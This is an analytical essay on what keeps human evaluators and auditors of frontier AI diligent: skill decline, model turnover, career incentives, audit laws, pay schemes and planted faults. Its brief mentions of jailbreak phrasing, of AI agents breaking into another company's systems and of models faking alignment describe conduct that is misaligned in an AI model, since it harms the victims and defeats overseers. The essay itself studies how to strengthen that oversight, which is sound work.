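In the Norwegian trial, the less experienced doctors found polyps more often than the experienced ones in every phase. They may have overestimated the size of the polyps, and the two groups examined different patients. But they also looked for longer. In examinations where they took no tissue, their median time was 10 minutes, compared with 9 for the experienced doctors. A less experienced doctor who takes more care can apparently match an experienced one at this task.

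A loss of human skill can do harm even when the machine stays on. Suppose a doctor and a machine each find 80 per cent of growths, independently of each other. Together they miss 4 per cent. If the doctor's rate drops to 60 per cent, they miss 8 per cent. Someone who uses one AI to check another may lose more from a similar decline in skill, because the two AIs may overlook the same faults.

Evaluators who start out with AI help may never acquire the skill. *The AI Expertise Paradox* (2026), an opinion piece in Issues in Science and Technology, argues that in professional work generally, people develop judgement by struggling with problems, and AI lets beginners produce good work without the struggle. The piece offers no data. The Norwegian beginners didn't get worse, but they had each done at least 100 colonoscopies before the trial began.

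### Knowledge of one model expires

Some of what an evaluator learns is general, such as how to design a check that can reveal a fault. The rest is specific to one model or test, such as which phrasing gets a particular chatbot past its safeguards. In the small experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, knowing how to program seems to have helped people find silent defects more than familiarity with AI agents did.

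An evaluator's knowledge of a model can become useless on the day the developer replaces it. Suppose her skill is 2, of which 1.2 is general skill and 0.8 is knowledge of the current model. With an effort of 0.8, she finds 80 per cent of the model's faults. If nothing she knows about the old model applies to the new one, she finds 62 per cent with the same effort, and would have to raise her effort to 1.33 to find 80 per cent again. She won't know to do so, because she doesn't see the faults she has begun to miss.

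Frequent model replacement also gives evaluators less time to learn each model. If an evaluator's knowledge of a model grows by 0.1 a month and she loses all of it when the model is replaced, her knowledge averages 0.6 when a new model comes once a year but only 0.2 when one comes every four months.

Anthropic reported in 2026 that its coding agent's success rate on its staff's hardest tasks had doubled in four months. Suppose the rate rose from 30 per cent in August 2025 to 60 per cent in December on the same kind of task. Failures would then have fallen from 70 to 40 in every 100 tasks, so at least 30 of the 70 that a user had learned to expect in August no longer happened in December. A user who kept watching for them would have been wasting effort, and might have missed new kinds of failure among the remaining 40. By contrast, the Norwegian trial used one version of its software from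 November 2021 to June 2025, so anything a doctor learned about its false alarms remained true.

A tester's knowledge of a test also loses value as models approach the highest possible score. Suppose a test has 200 problems and the answer key is wrong for four of them. If a model solves 80 problems, the tester has about 120 failures to study, nearly all of them real. A later model that scores 196 may have failed only the four faulty problems. Even if the tester knows the test well, she can no longer use it to find out what the model can't do, and she needs general skill to build a harder one.

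### When less effort is enough

Skilled evaluators should often spend less time on a case, but not so little that they only find as many faults as before. In the formula, one more unit of effort prevents harm worth

*H* × *s* × exp(−*s* × *a*),

where *H* is the harm that all the faults would do if nobody found them, *s* is skill and *a* is effort. The evaluator should stop when this equals the cost of the unit, *c*. The share of faults she misses is then *c*/(*H* × *s*), so when her skill doubles, her misses should halve.

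Suppose that 1.56 is the right effort for an evaluator with a skill of 1, who then misses 21 per cent of faults. When her skill reaches 2, she should cut her effort to 1.13 and miss about 10.5 per cent. If she cut it to 0.78 instead, she would still find 79 per cent, and her employer would see nothing wrong, but half of the faults she missed would have been worth finding. At a skill of 4.8, the right effort is about 0.65, twice the effort in period 20 of the career model.

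A better system also justifies less effort. If it produces half as many faults, *H* halves, and the right effort for someone with a skill of 1 falls from 1.56 to 0.87. She then misses 42 per cent of the faults instead of 21, but there are half as many faults, so the number she misses stays the same. This gives an employer a rough test of whether an evaluator has eased off for good reasons. If the cases are as numerous and the faults as harmful as before, she should miss no more faults than she used to, and fewer if she has become more skilled. The employer can estimate how many she misses by planting faults or using a second evaluator.

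Experienced users of coding agents approve fewer steps in advance but interrupt more often. They could pass this test if their interruptions catch what step-by-step approval used to catch. Evaluators are most likely to fail it just after a new model arrives, when they keep the short routine that worked on the old one. They may also fail it if the system starts doing more dangerous work. If the system makes no more mistakes than before but each missed one does ten times as much harm, the right effort rises by 2.3 for an evaluator with a skill of 1 and by 1.15 for one with a skill of 2.

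## How do career incentives work for auditors and evaluators of frontier AI?

Until the middle of 2026, no American state required a frontier developer to have an outside audit. By the end of November, Illinois had passed such a requirement, California had passed a law to register AI auditors, and Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed to let evaluators work inside their companies. Evaluators now have something like a labour market, with rules about who may hire whom. Nobody appears to have tested the career models on evaluators, so any prediction about their effort has to be inferred from those models and from their terms of work.

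### Who hires evaluators

Public bodies test models and pay others to help. METR names the UK's AI Security Institute as a partner and funder, and it has a technical assistance contract with the European AI Office. Most of METR's money comes from donations. It accepts none from AI companies or employees of frontier developers, though the companies give it a good deal of free access to their models. Its website lists 25 technical staff. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) describes METR, Apollo Research and Transluce as among a handful of small, mostly nonprofit groups, and reports that nobody has settled how to fund their growing role.

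Commercial firms have also entered the market. Anthropic chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting company Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. An embedded evaluator works inside the developer with roughly an employee's access. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic pays for this work and already runs a joint business group with Accenture. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the developers they assess.

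The idea of embedding evaluators spread quickly after 12 September 2026, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to do it and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised the same. On 29 September, six companies signed a White House document that included a pledge to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) explains that these steps are voluntary.

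The developers and the evaluators then had to agree on who would control the findings. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites two people familiar with the talks who said Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this didn't accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval rights over whole reports. Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees were now based at the company. Anthropic can't veto what they publish, but it can require them to redact passages in a few categories fixed in advance. METR may say publicly if it thinks the redactions are excessive, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*.

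OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months and will publish two reports. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger thezvi welcomed the choice of partners but argued that the arrangement falls short of Altman's promise because the evaluators get selected materials instead of an employee's access.

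### What the two state laws require

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire a third-party auditor every year from 2028 if they build the largest models and have annual revenue above $500 million. The auditor must check whether the developer has complied with the act's rules on safety plans and public reporting, and must assess its internal controls. The law firm Skadden notes in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that only Illinois requires such an audit, though its act otherwise resembles the laws of California and New York. A developer may follow a federal law instead if the state's emergency management agency designates one with equivalent audit requirements.

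California's AB 1405, which became law on 9 September 2026, regulates AI auditors but does not require developers to hire them. From 2029, anyone who sells or carries out audits of the controls an AI system needs to comply with state law must first join a public register. The state can remove auditors who break the rules (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). MLex (2026) reports that another California measure, SB 813, creates a framework for independent organisations that verify AI systems, and quotes a policy analyst who expects 2027 to be "the year of the AI audit".

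### Who can see an evaluator's record

Career incentives depend on future employers seeing a worker's results, but much of an AI evaluator's work is secret. METR (2026) sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, from public to "internally siloed", which limits how much its staff know about one another's work. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see what the embedded team is doing.

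Anthropic, by contrast, encourages its employees to share information with the embedded evaluators as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. Those employees will presumably learn which evaluators ask good questions and which miss things. Anthropic may therefore know more about an evaluator's ability than any other potential employer does, and perhaps more than some people at METR. If that is right, an evaluator who works hard to advance her career has the most reason to impress the company she is evaluating.

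Outsiders would learn more if published reports named the people who did the work. In Illinois, the audit report must list everyone involved, disclose their conflicts of interest and carry the lead auditor's signature. The developer must publish a copy within 30 days of receiving it, but can redact it for reasons such as trade secrets and public safety. California's register will list each auditor's business name, certifications and a description of its methods, but it won't necessarily identify any individual. The auditor must sign each California audit report, but the auditor can be a corporation. The report goes to the developer, which doesn't have to publish it.

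Employers still learn little about each person's work from a list of names. In the two-period version of Holmström's model, a person working alone exerts effort of one half when ability and luck vary equally. Suppose that six such people work on an audit and employers see only their combined output. An extra unit of work by one member then raises employers' estimate of her ability by only one twelfth of a unit, so her effort falls to one twelfth. Her own firm can probably see who did what, which would restore some of the incentive. The lead auditor should have the strongest reason to protect her reputation, because her signature singles her out.

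Very little of this information helps anyone study whether individual evaluators become less diligent. METR's website gives names and roles but no starting dates, and no record of how often anyone was right. Its page *Michael Chen* lists him as a former employee without giving the dates he joined and left. Researchers could partly reconstruct careers from archived staff pages and the author lists of reports. From 2028, the Illinois reports should also show whether the same people return to the same developer year after year, unless developers redact the names. Researchers could then measure how long evaluators have worked with a developer, but not how accurate they are.

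### Whether missed faults come to light

A missed fault can hurt an evaluator's reputation only if it comes to light. Some faults have become public. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and METR and Redwood Research investigated. But such an incident doesn't show that an earlier evaluator was careless. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood, told NPR that it is "very difficult" to make sure test results are informative outside the test settings. If even a careful test often fails to predict what a model will do, employers should put little weight on a missed fault when they judge the evaluator.

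The Illinois law will produce better information, though mostly for officials. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 72 hours, or within 24 if someone's life is in immediate danger. The state's emergency management agency and its attorney general can also request audit reports, so they could check whether an auditor had approved the controls that later failed. Outsiders mostly couldn't, because the act exempts incident reports from freedom of information requests and requires the agency to publish only anonymous, combined figures. A missed fault would therefore hurt an auditor's career only if officials acted on what they knew or the incident became public in some other way.

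The Illinois audit has a narrow scope. It checks whether the developer carried out the reviews in its published plan, so an auditor's mistakes are easier to identify than if she were vaguely instructed to find out whether a model is "safe". But an auditor can check this perfectly and still approve a company whose plan overlooks the main danger. Career incentives would make her careful about the developer's compliance but give her little reason to look beyond it.

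Reports that state their limits also help employers judge evaluators fairly. Apollo's reports on OpenAI will list questions that the team couldn't assess, and California will require auditors to describe gaps in their evidence. If a fault turns up later, readers can see whether the evaluator claimed to have looked for it. But an evaluator can also protect herself by listing anything difficult as outside the audit.

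Time is another problem. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs, quoted in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, warns that "employee-level access means employee-level volume", and expects six people to spend most of their capacity keeping up with documents. If he is right, the team may miss a fault only because it is too small, much as a patent examiner may miss prior art only because she has too few hours.

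### How fast the required skills change

The rapid replacement of models should help sustain testers' career incentives, but it may also make their results harder to interpret. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that moving from a single model to a system, and then to several agents working together, adds "a lot more sources of variance".

In Holmström's model, the effects of larger shifts in ability and greater noise can cancel out. If both variances grew tenfold, effort would settle at the same level as before. Faster progress in AI strengthens the incentive only if employers can still tell good testing from bad.

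The work of auditors who check compliance probably changes less over time. AI systems will change, but the auditors will ask much the same questions each year about whether a company followed its own procedures and gave its safety staff enough authority. Employers could learn a lead auditor's ability after a few audits, and her career incentive might then fade, as it does in the version of the model with fixed ability.

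### Who the next employer is likely to be

An evaluator's next job may be at another testing group, a public institute or a developer, and these employers may want different things. A testing group that depends on public trust has reason to hire someone known for finding faults, as does a developer's own safety team, since faults found early are easier to fix. But a developer might also prefer people who cause no trouble, and a commercial auditor might promote whoever keeps the client. Hong and Kubik's study of security analysts found that both accuracy and optimism helped careers, so the labour market for evaluators may not reward accuracy alone.

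Anthropic told Reuters that evaluators it has worked with before control their conclusions and what they publish. With new firms, it reserves the right to comment on and approve reports while the two sides establish a working relationship. A new firm therefore has to earn its independence from the company it is assessing. This could make the firm careful or eager to please the company, and readers of its first report would have trouble telling which.

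Evaluators also depend on the developer's employees, who have their own careers to consider. OpenAI fired three people in October 2026 for breaking its rules on access to sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this, according to CNBC. Balesni said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. When employees won't talk to an evaluator, she finds less with the same effort, so her results become a worse guide to how hard she worked.

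An evaluator's reputation depends on her public record, but she may do excellent work that never enters it. For example, Apollo's agreement with OpenAI lets Apollo publish what it learns from conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions.

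### When outside offers are rare

Holmström assumed that many employers compete for each worker. Stratton (2026), in *Motivation Under Monopsony*, considers the case where outside offers arrive only occasionally. The wage then stays the same unless one side can credibly threaten to end the job. A disappointed employer can make that threat at any time, but a worker who has done well can make it only if she has an outside offer.

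Suppose a tester earns 100, the amount her employer expects her to produce, and each new result moves that expectation halfway towards the result. If she produces 80, the expectation falls to 90 and so does her pay. If she produces 120, the expectation rises to 110, but her pay rises only if another employer makes an offer. With a one-in-five chance of an offer, the good result raises her pay by 2 on average, while the equally bad one costs her 10.

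This gives her a strong reason to do acceptable work and little reason to do better. How hard she tries also depends on how secure she is. If her employer expects 120 from her and still pays 100, her result can fall as low as 80 before the employer has reason to cut her pay. Stratton concludes that secure workers make too little effort, while insecure ones work hard but avoid risks.

Avoiding risks could be especially harmful in testing. Suppose a tester can run a standard set of tests, which reliably produce work worth 100, or try an unusual attack, which is equally likely to produce work worth 130 or 80. The unusual attack is worth more on average. But it would raise her pay by 15 only if she succeeded and also received an outside offer, whereas failure would always cost her 10. If the chance of an offer is 20%, she would lose 3.5 on average by trying the attack, so she runs the standard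 tests. She would prefer the attack only if the chance of an offer were above two thirds. A group of testers who all reasoned this way would do competent work but seldom find anything new.

The assumptions only partly fit frontier evaluation. Evaluators can still get many offers in a field with few employers if those employers compete for the same people. Demand for evaluators grew sharply in the autumn of 2026, and the new laws should increase it further. Engineers who can test frontier models can presumably also find work building software. Their chance of an outside offer may be high, which would make their incentives similar to those in Holmström's model.

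Secrecy makes Stratton's result more plausible. In another version of the model, a worker can always approach other firms, but those firms see her performance only occasionally. When they haven't seen it, they suspect that anyone willing to leave isn't very good, so they won't make a competitive offer. The worker is then in nearly the same position as one who gets few offers. An evaluator whose best work is in a confidential report has this problem even when many companies are hiring.

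Developers' fear of leaks could also make job offers to evaluators rarer. Reuters reported that the talks included possibly banning embedded evaluators from working at two developers at once. Clubic reports that METR's team may also work for other companies, and that Anthropic withholds the design of its models partly for this reason. A ban would protect trade secrets, but fewer potential employers would know an evaluator's work.

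Stratton's result also depends on how people negotiate pay. If the two sides negotiate from scratch each time instead of treating the old wage as the default, good and bad results affect pay equally. In the example, if a tester without an outside offer got half of her expected output, a result 20 above or below expectations would change her average pay by 6 in either direction. Her incentives would be weaker than under full competition, but she would have no special reason to avoid the unusual attack. Freelance testers on short contracts may be close to this case, while permanent staff at an institute or an audit firm are probably closer to Stratton's main model.

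In the model, a bad result lowers pay because the employer notices it, but the faults an evaluator misses often go unnoticed. The penalty for carelessness may therefore be as weak as the reward for excellence. Stratton's argument is most persuasive for failures a manager can see, such as a late report or an expensive experiment that found nothing.

### Should evaluators and developers exchange staff?

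One argument for letting people move between developers and evaluators is that evaluators need expertise. The Illinois law requires auditors to have experience employing or contracting with people who understand the safety of frontier models. Anthropic wants evaluators who can recognise how a test might go wrong, for instance because a model is only pretending to share its developer's aims. Working for a developer is an obvious way to learn this, and METR's founder, Barnes, worked at OpenAI. Barring people with recent experience at a developer would leave even fewer candidates in a field where a leading group has 25 technical staff.

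An evaluator who used to work for a developer may judge old colleagues kindly, and one who hopes to work for a developer may write with that job in mind. Former employees may also have obligations to the developer. Barnes writes that she sold all her OpenAI shares "to minimize real or perceived [conflict of interest] with METR's work". She had also signed a non-disparagement agreement when she left OpenAI, though she later received legal advice that it was unlikely to be enforceable. Her case suggests that former employees can reduce their conflicts of interest while keeping their expertise, but that a non-disparagement agreement is harder to get rid of than shares.

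The best evidence against the fear that evaluators soften their judgements is a single case. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed a risk report by Anthropic and wrote, "We do not think the report adequately supports its conclusion". Among other things, it criticised the small sample and the wording of a survey Anthropic had relied on. Five months later, Anthropic gave METR's team a desk and broad access, so the harsh criticism evidently hadn't ended the relationship. But METR takes no money from developers and is unusually well known, so a company that wants to look trustworthy gains more by inviting METR than by inviting a little-known group. The case is weak evidence of what would happen to a smaller group, or to an individual who wanted a job at Anthropic.

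Brundage and colleagues want both independence and deep expertise. They propose cooling-off periods for people moving in either direction between industry and audit roles, and suggest that organisations without enough expertise could subcontract or form consortia. The two state laws restrict job moves less than the cooling-off proposal would.

| | Illinois audit law | California register law | Proposal by Brundage and colleagues |
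|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Developer may pay, but not according to results | Auditor may receive reasonable payment | Urgently explore ways to make auditors less dependent on developers' money |
| Financial ties | Neither side may have a financial interest in the other | No interest or relationship that would reasonably be expected to impair independence | Mandatory disclosure |
| Moving from developer to auditor | No specific rule | Twelve-month wait before auditing work for which the person had material responsibility | Cooling-off period |
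| Moving from auditor to developer | No specific rule | No seeking or accepting a job with the developer during the audit | Cooling-off period |

Earlier versions of the California bill would have barred auditors from taking a job with a developer for 12 months after auditing it. The final law dropped this restriction. It prevents auditors from negotiating a job with the developer during the audit, but they can apply within days of finishing, so they may do the audit while hoping to be hired. Licensed accountants can follow their own profession's independence rules instead.

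Neither law stops a developer from replacing an auditor who wrote an unfavourable report. Illinois forbids payment that depends on the result, but the developer hires an auditor every year and can choose a different one next time. Brundage and colleagues propose standard terms of engagement to stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors. They also want a nonprofit "auditor of auditors", modelled on the PCAOB, which oversees American financial auditors. The government would approve the nonprofit's standards, and the nonprofit could hold auditors accountable, for example by revoking their accreditation.

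Stratton's model shows that cooling-off periods can weaken the incentive to do good work. If the audited developer knows an evaluator's work best, it is also the employer most likely to offer her a job for doing it well. Suppose that half of the tester's outside offers would come from that developer. A ban on accepting them would cut her average reward for a good result from 2 to 1, while a bad result would still lose her 10. Brundage and colleagues also recommend that funders pay for and publish independent assessments of audits and auditors. If those assessments identified individuals, other employers could see who had done good work and make them offers.

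## Do checks, pay and being observed keep evaluators diligent?

When an evaluator's career no longer gives her much reason to be careful, her employer can try paying for good results, checking a sample of her verdicts or watching how she works. Each of these can also make her verdicts worse, depending on what the employer rewards and what it can see.

### Bonuses that grow as careers advance

*Optimal Incentive Contracts in the Presence of Career Concerns* (Gibbons and Murphy, 1991) argues that employers should consider a worker's total incentive, which is the career incentive plus the incentive in the contract. As the career incentive weakens, performance pay should replace it, so bonuses should be most important just before retirement.

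A bonus also weakens the career incentive. If a worker's bonus is 40 cents of each dollar she produces, her salary covers only the other 60 cents, so a better reputation adds less to her salary. The table includes this effect for the earlier example of a 20-period career with fixed ability, where the employer is assumed to want a total incentive of 0.6, because a full incentive of 1 would make the worker bear all the risk from luck in her results.

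| Period | Incentive from career | Bonus per extra dollar of output |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.48 | $0.12 |
| 10 | 0.21 | $0.39 |
| 15 | 0.09 | $0.51 |
| 20 | 0 | $0.60 |

In the first three periods, she needs no bonus at all.

Gibbons and Murphy found support for their prediction in how chief executives' pay moved with company share prices. The economist Sherwin Rosen also expected executives' pay to depend more on current performance as their careers advance, and wrote that the available evidence supported this. But among the managers that Camargo and colleagues studied, bonuses eventually became a smaller share of pay. All of this evidence is about how companies pay people, and it doesn't show that older executives would slack without bonuses or that bonuses stop them. Evaluators also have nothing like a chief executive's share price, which anyone can look up.

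### What an evaluator's bonus should reward

Paying an evaluator by the obvious measures, faults found or cases approved, would distort her verdicts. If she earns $10 for every fault she reports and loses nothing for a false alarm, she earns most by reporting anything with the slightest chance of being a fault. She also earns more by reporting ten trivial faults than by spending a week finding one dangerous one. When the system improves, her income falls even if she works as hard as before. If she is instead paid $10 for every approval, she earns most by approving every case without reading it.

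A better scheme counts both missed faults and false alarms. Suppose a missed fault leads to six hours of repair work and a false alarm wastes two hours. Reporting a possible fault is then worthwhile whenever its probability exceeds 2/(6 + 2), or 25 per cent. An employer can give the evaluator the same threshold by paying her $6 for each real fault she reports and deducting $2 for each false alarm. This gives her a reason to report honestly and some reason to look harder.

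To reward accuracy, an employer needs an independent way to establish which reports were right. If the developer decides, it can save money and embarrassment by calling real faults false alarms. The Illinois audit law avoids part of this problem by forbidding payment that depends on the result, but a flat fee gives the auditor no reason to do more than the minimum.

### An experiment on pollution auditors

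Regulators in the Indian state of Gujarat had such a source, because a second team could remeasure a factory's emissions. Factories there chose and paid the private auditors who measured their pollution. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) tested a different arrangement in a two-year field experiment with 473 factories. For a randomly chosen half, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central pool and had some of their readings re-checked. In the second year, they also paid those auditors more for accurate reports.

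Under the old system, auditors typically reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. They reported that 7 per cent of factories broke the limit for particulates (soot and dust), but the re-checks found that 59 per cent did. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80 per cent. The factories then reduced their pollution by about 0.21 standard deviations, presumably because they could no longer count on a favourable report.

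A Harvard Business School summary for managers understates the result. It says audits were 80 per cent more likely to give a falsely rosy picture when the factory chose and paid the auditor, but the new system cut false reports by 80 per cent. If the new system produced 10 false reports, the summary's figure would imply 18 under the old one, whereas an 80 per cent cut implies 50.

This is unusually good evidence, because factories were chosen at random to get the new system and the researchers could compare the auditors' reports with the truth. But it can't show which change was responsible, because the same factories got all of them. Separating the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks would take eight groups of factories, one for each combination. The changes may also depend on one another. Re-checks might achieve little if a factory could still drop an honest auditor,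 and central payment without re-checks would let an auditor collect the fee and invent the numbers. The effect of the accuracy bonus is also hard to separate, because the bonus began after the auditors had had a year to get used to the re-checks.

The experiment also measured honesty more directly than diligence. An auditor who plans to report a figure just under the limit has no reason to measure carefully, or at all. Some of the false reports therefore probably came from auditors who skipped work, but others may have come from auditors who took a proper reading and then changed it.

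Illinois lets frontier developers choose and pay their own auditors, much as Gujarat's factories did before the reform. Copying that reform in full would be harder for AI. A second team can check a factory's pollution reading by measuring at the same chimney a few weeks later, but two teams may reasonably disagree about whether an AI company's safety controls are adequate.

### Planting faults with known answers

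An employer that can't re-check real cases can slip artificial ones, with faults it already knows about, into an evaluator's ordinary work and count how many of the faults she catches.

Planting known faults can show whether an evaluator who used to find 60 faults a month and now finds 30 is checking a better system or reading less carefully. Suppose her employer plants 40 faults. If she catches 30 of them, her detection rate is 75 per cent, so the 30 real faults she found were probably out of a total of about 40. If she catches only 15 of the planted faults, there were probably about 80 real ones, and she missed most of them.

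The estimate is rough when there are few planted faults. With 40, a measured rate of 75 per cent has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. An employer would need about 330 planted faults before a fall from 75 to 65 per cent, and another 330 after it, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the fall. A labelling platform can plant that many for each rater, but a team that tests three models a year can't.

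The planted faults must also be as hard to find as real ones. In Hata and colleagues' study, a stricter threshold didn't make image labellers more accurate, but the hidden questions were very easy. An evaluator who learns to recognise planted faults can catch them all while skimming everything else.

Airport security has used this method for years. Software inserts an image of a gun or knife into the X-ray of a real bag, and the screener learns at once whether she caught it. This is done partly because people are bad at finding things they rarely see. In a 2005 experiment by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, people searched pictures of jumbled objects for a tool. They missed 7 per cent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 per cent when only one picture in a hundred did. Faults are also rare in a very reliable AI system, and planting more of them should make its evaluator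 less likely to miss one.

In 2013, Wolfe and other researchers reported similar results for 125 newly trained American airport screeners who searched simulated bags. At first, no more than 5 per cent of the bags contained threats, and the screeners received no feedback. They then searched a block of bags in which half contained threats, this time with feedback, followed by another block with few threats. They detected a larger share of the threats when threats were common, and in the final block they still did better than at the start.

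The screeners may have improved without looking more carefully. After the block with many threats, they were also more willing to call something a threat, which catches more real threats but causes more false alarms. Practice could explain some of the gain, since the better block came last. The test also took place in a single session at the end of training, so it can't show whether planted threats keep a screener attentive for ten years.

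### When the employer can see how someone works

An employer can watch the process instead of checking results, for example by recording how often a reviewer accepts an AI tool's advice. Almog (2025), in *Barriers to AI Adoption*, tested how this affects people who label data. He hired 450 American freelancers through the website Upwork to sort 50 blurred images into 16 categories. Workers chose a category for each image, then saw the answer of an AI that was right 85 per cent of the time. If the two answers differed, workers could keep their own or switch to the AI's.

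The job paid $10, and 30 per cent of the workers would be invited back at double the rate, partly on the advice of a personnel specialist. In one group, the specialist saw only each worker's final accuracy. In the other groups, she also saw how often the worker had switched to the AI's answer. All the workers knew what she would see, and that she had been told to favour whoever would be most accurate at the same task with the same AI.

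| | Switching hidden | Switching visible |
|---|---|---|
| Images on which the worker switched to the AI's answer | 30.5% | 26.2% |
| Accuracy of first answers | 55.3% | 56.1% |
| Accuracy of final answers | 79.1% | 76.4% |
| Seconds spent on first answer | 21.3 | 23.4 |

People whose switching was visible took about two seconds longer over their first answers, though this difference could be chance. Even if they were trying harder, their first answers were not more accurate to a statistically significant degree, and they didn't become better at spotting the AI's mistakes. When Almog randomly cancelled 14 per cent of the other group's switches in the results, that group's gain from using the AI dropped to almost exactly that of the workers whose switching was visible. The visible workers had rejected advice more or less at random to look independent, which lowered their accuracy by 2.7 percentage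 points.

Their fear was justified. Almog later asked 93 of the returning workers to score other people's records, and paid them more when the workers they scored highly were more accurate. An extra percentage point of accuracy raised a worker's score by 1 point, and an extra percentage point of switching lowered it by 0.36. If a worker is 60 per cent sure of her own answer and the AI is 85 per cent likely to be right, switching raises her expected accuracy by 0.25 of an answer but lowers her score as much as losing 0.36 of a correct answer would. A worker who wants a high score therefore keeps her own answer, even though it is less likely to be right. The scorers were supposed to predict final accuracy, which they could already see, so the penalty is hard to justify on the grounds that people who seldom switch may usually have been right the first time.

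Telling workers that the specialist already knew about their good track records made no difference. The effect was similar for workers with a lot of experience on the platform and those with little, which is mild evidence against the idea that established workers can ignore how they look. But everyone in the study had some experience, and nobody was near the end of a long relationship with this employer.

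Almog's experiment shows that adding a measure of behaviour to a measure of results can make the results worse. Li and colleagues' model of reviewers who overrule an AI to seem competent predicts the same mistake. The experiment is not evidence against checking accuracy, because the specialist could see accuracy in every group. It also cannot show whether being evaluated makes people try harder, since everybody was evaluated.

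*When an AI Judges Your Work* (Almog, Lippman and Martin, 2026) discusses an earlier study of what happened when professional tennis players gained the right to have a ball-tracking system review an umpire's call. Umpires made fewer mistakes overall, but they also called more balls in, so a larger share of their mistakes were balls that had landed out. Wrongly calling a ball out stops the rally and is more embarrassing to have corrected. Closely checking evaluators' results can therefore make them more accurate while pushing them towards whichever error attracts less blame.

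### When software grades the work

Human checking is expensive, so employers may want to use AI to grade evaluators. Two experiments published in 2026 compared human and AI graders, but their participants were writers, so the results apply to evaluators only by analogy.

Almog, Lippman and Martin paid 208 people to write captions for 20 photographs. Some knew that a graduate student would judge their captions, and others knew that ChatGPT would. In both groups, the best 30 per cent of captions for each photograph earned $1 each. Grading everything with ChatGPT cost $11.67, while three graduate students took an average of 54 hours each and cost $6,480 in total.

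| | Human judge | ChatGPT as judge |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 229 characters | 251 characters |
| Average time per caption | 94 seconds | 85 seconds |
| Captions with pasted text | 10.4% | 20.1% |
| Average grade from students (out of 9) | 4.97 | 5.07 |
| Average grade from ChatGPT (out of 9) | 6.32 | 6.05 |

People writing for ChatGPT produced more text in less time. The time difference disappears after controlling for pasting, which may indicate the use of an outside tool such as a chatbot. So the main change in effort seems to be that more people got help, while those who wrote their own captions worked about as long as before.

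The effect on quality is less clear. Almog and colleagues report that captions written for ChatGPT were worse by 12 to 21 per cent of a standard deviation, but only after adjusting for length. Without the adjustment, students rated them 0.10 points higher than the other captions. They were also 22 characters longer, and students gave about one more point for every 100 extra characters, so the extra length was worth about 0.22 points, more than the 0.10-point difference. Whether the adjustment is fair depends on whether the extra words told the reader anything.

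In *Algorithm Aversion in Prosocial Tasks*, Abel, Dawi and colleagues (2026) asked 1,491 volunteers to write a message persuading people to donate to a food bank. They varied whether people or an AI would judge the message and whether good ratings earned money. With human judges, unpaid volunteers wrote for 294 seconds on average, and pay added 42 seconds.

With an AI judge, volunteers who cared less about food shortages wrote for 36 seconds less without performance pay and 40 seconds less with it, a fall of 12 to 14 per cent. Abel and colleagues found no detectable effect among the more committed volunteers. The shorter writing time did little harm to the quality of the messages, because an extra 162 seconds of writing went with a rise in quality of only 0.08 standard deviations.

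Many participants doubted that an AI could recognise a good message. That doubt accounts for roughly a quarter of the lost time among the less committed, and telling volunteers that the AI would use human criteria didn't help. A rater might react the same way if software scored the reasoning behind her verdicts. She would have less reason to doubt software that only compared her answers with known ones, since that takes no judgement. If the results carry over to evaluators, those who care least about the harm a missed fault does are the most likely to slack under an AI grader.

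### Who should see an evaluator's scores?

An employer that has measured its evaluators has to decide whether to publish their scores. *Rating Multiple Agents with Career Concerns* (Yildirim, 2026) extends the two-period version of Holmström's model to several workers whose talents are related, perhaps because they had the same training. Their employer chooses how to turn everyone's results into ratings. Firms that might hire a worker see only that worker's rating if ratings are confidential, and everyone's ratings if they are public.

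Public ratings never produce more effort than confidential ones in this model, and they can produce less, because a colleague's results are also evidence about a worker's talent. Suppose two testers' talents have a correlation of 0.5, and talent and noise have equal variances. A firm that sees only one tester's score gives it a weight of 0.50, so her effort is 0.50. A firm that sees both gives her own score a weight of 0.47 and her colleague's 0.13. Her effort falls to 0.47 because part of her reputation now depends on her colleague's work. If the correlation is 0.9, her effort falls to 0.37.

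Expected wages are the same whether ratings are public or confidential. Workers therefore prefer public ratings, because they can work less for the same pay, and employers prefer confidential ones. If ratings must be public and workers find effort about equally burdensome, Yildirim finds that the employer should publish all the results. Publishing everything is also best when there is only one worker.

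A confidential rating should sometimes include colleagues' results too. The best rating gives a worker some credit for her colleagues' success when her own score is mostly noise, and compares her with them when her score is precise. Yildirim suggests that the best rating may therefore shift from comparing colleagues towards sharing credit among them over a career, as employers become surer of a worker's talent. This is a conjecture, because the model has only two periods.

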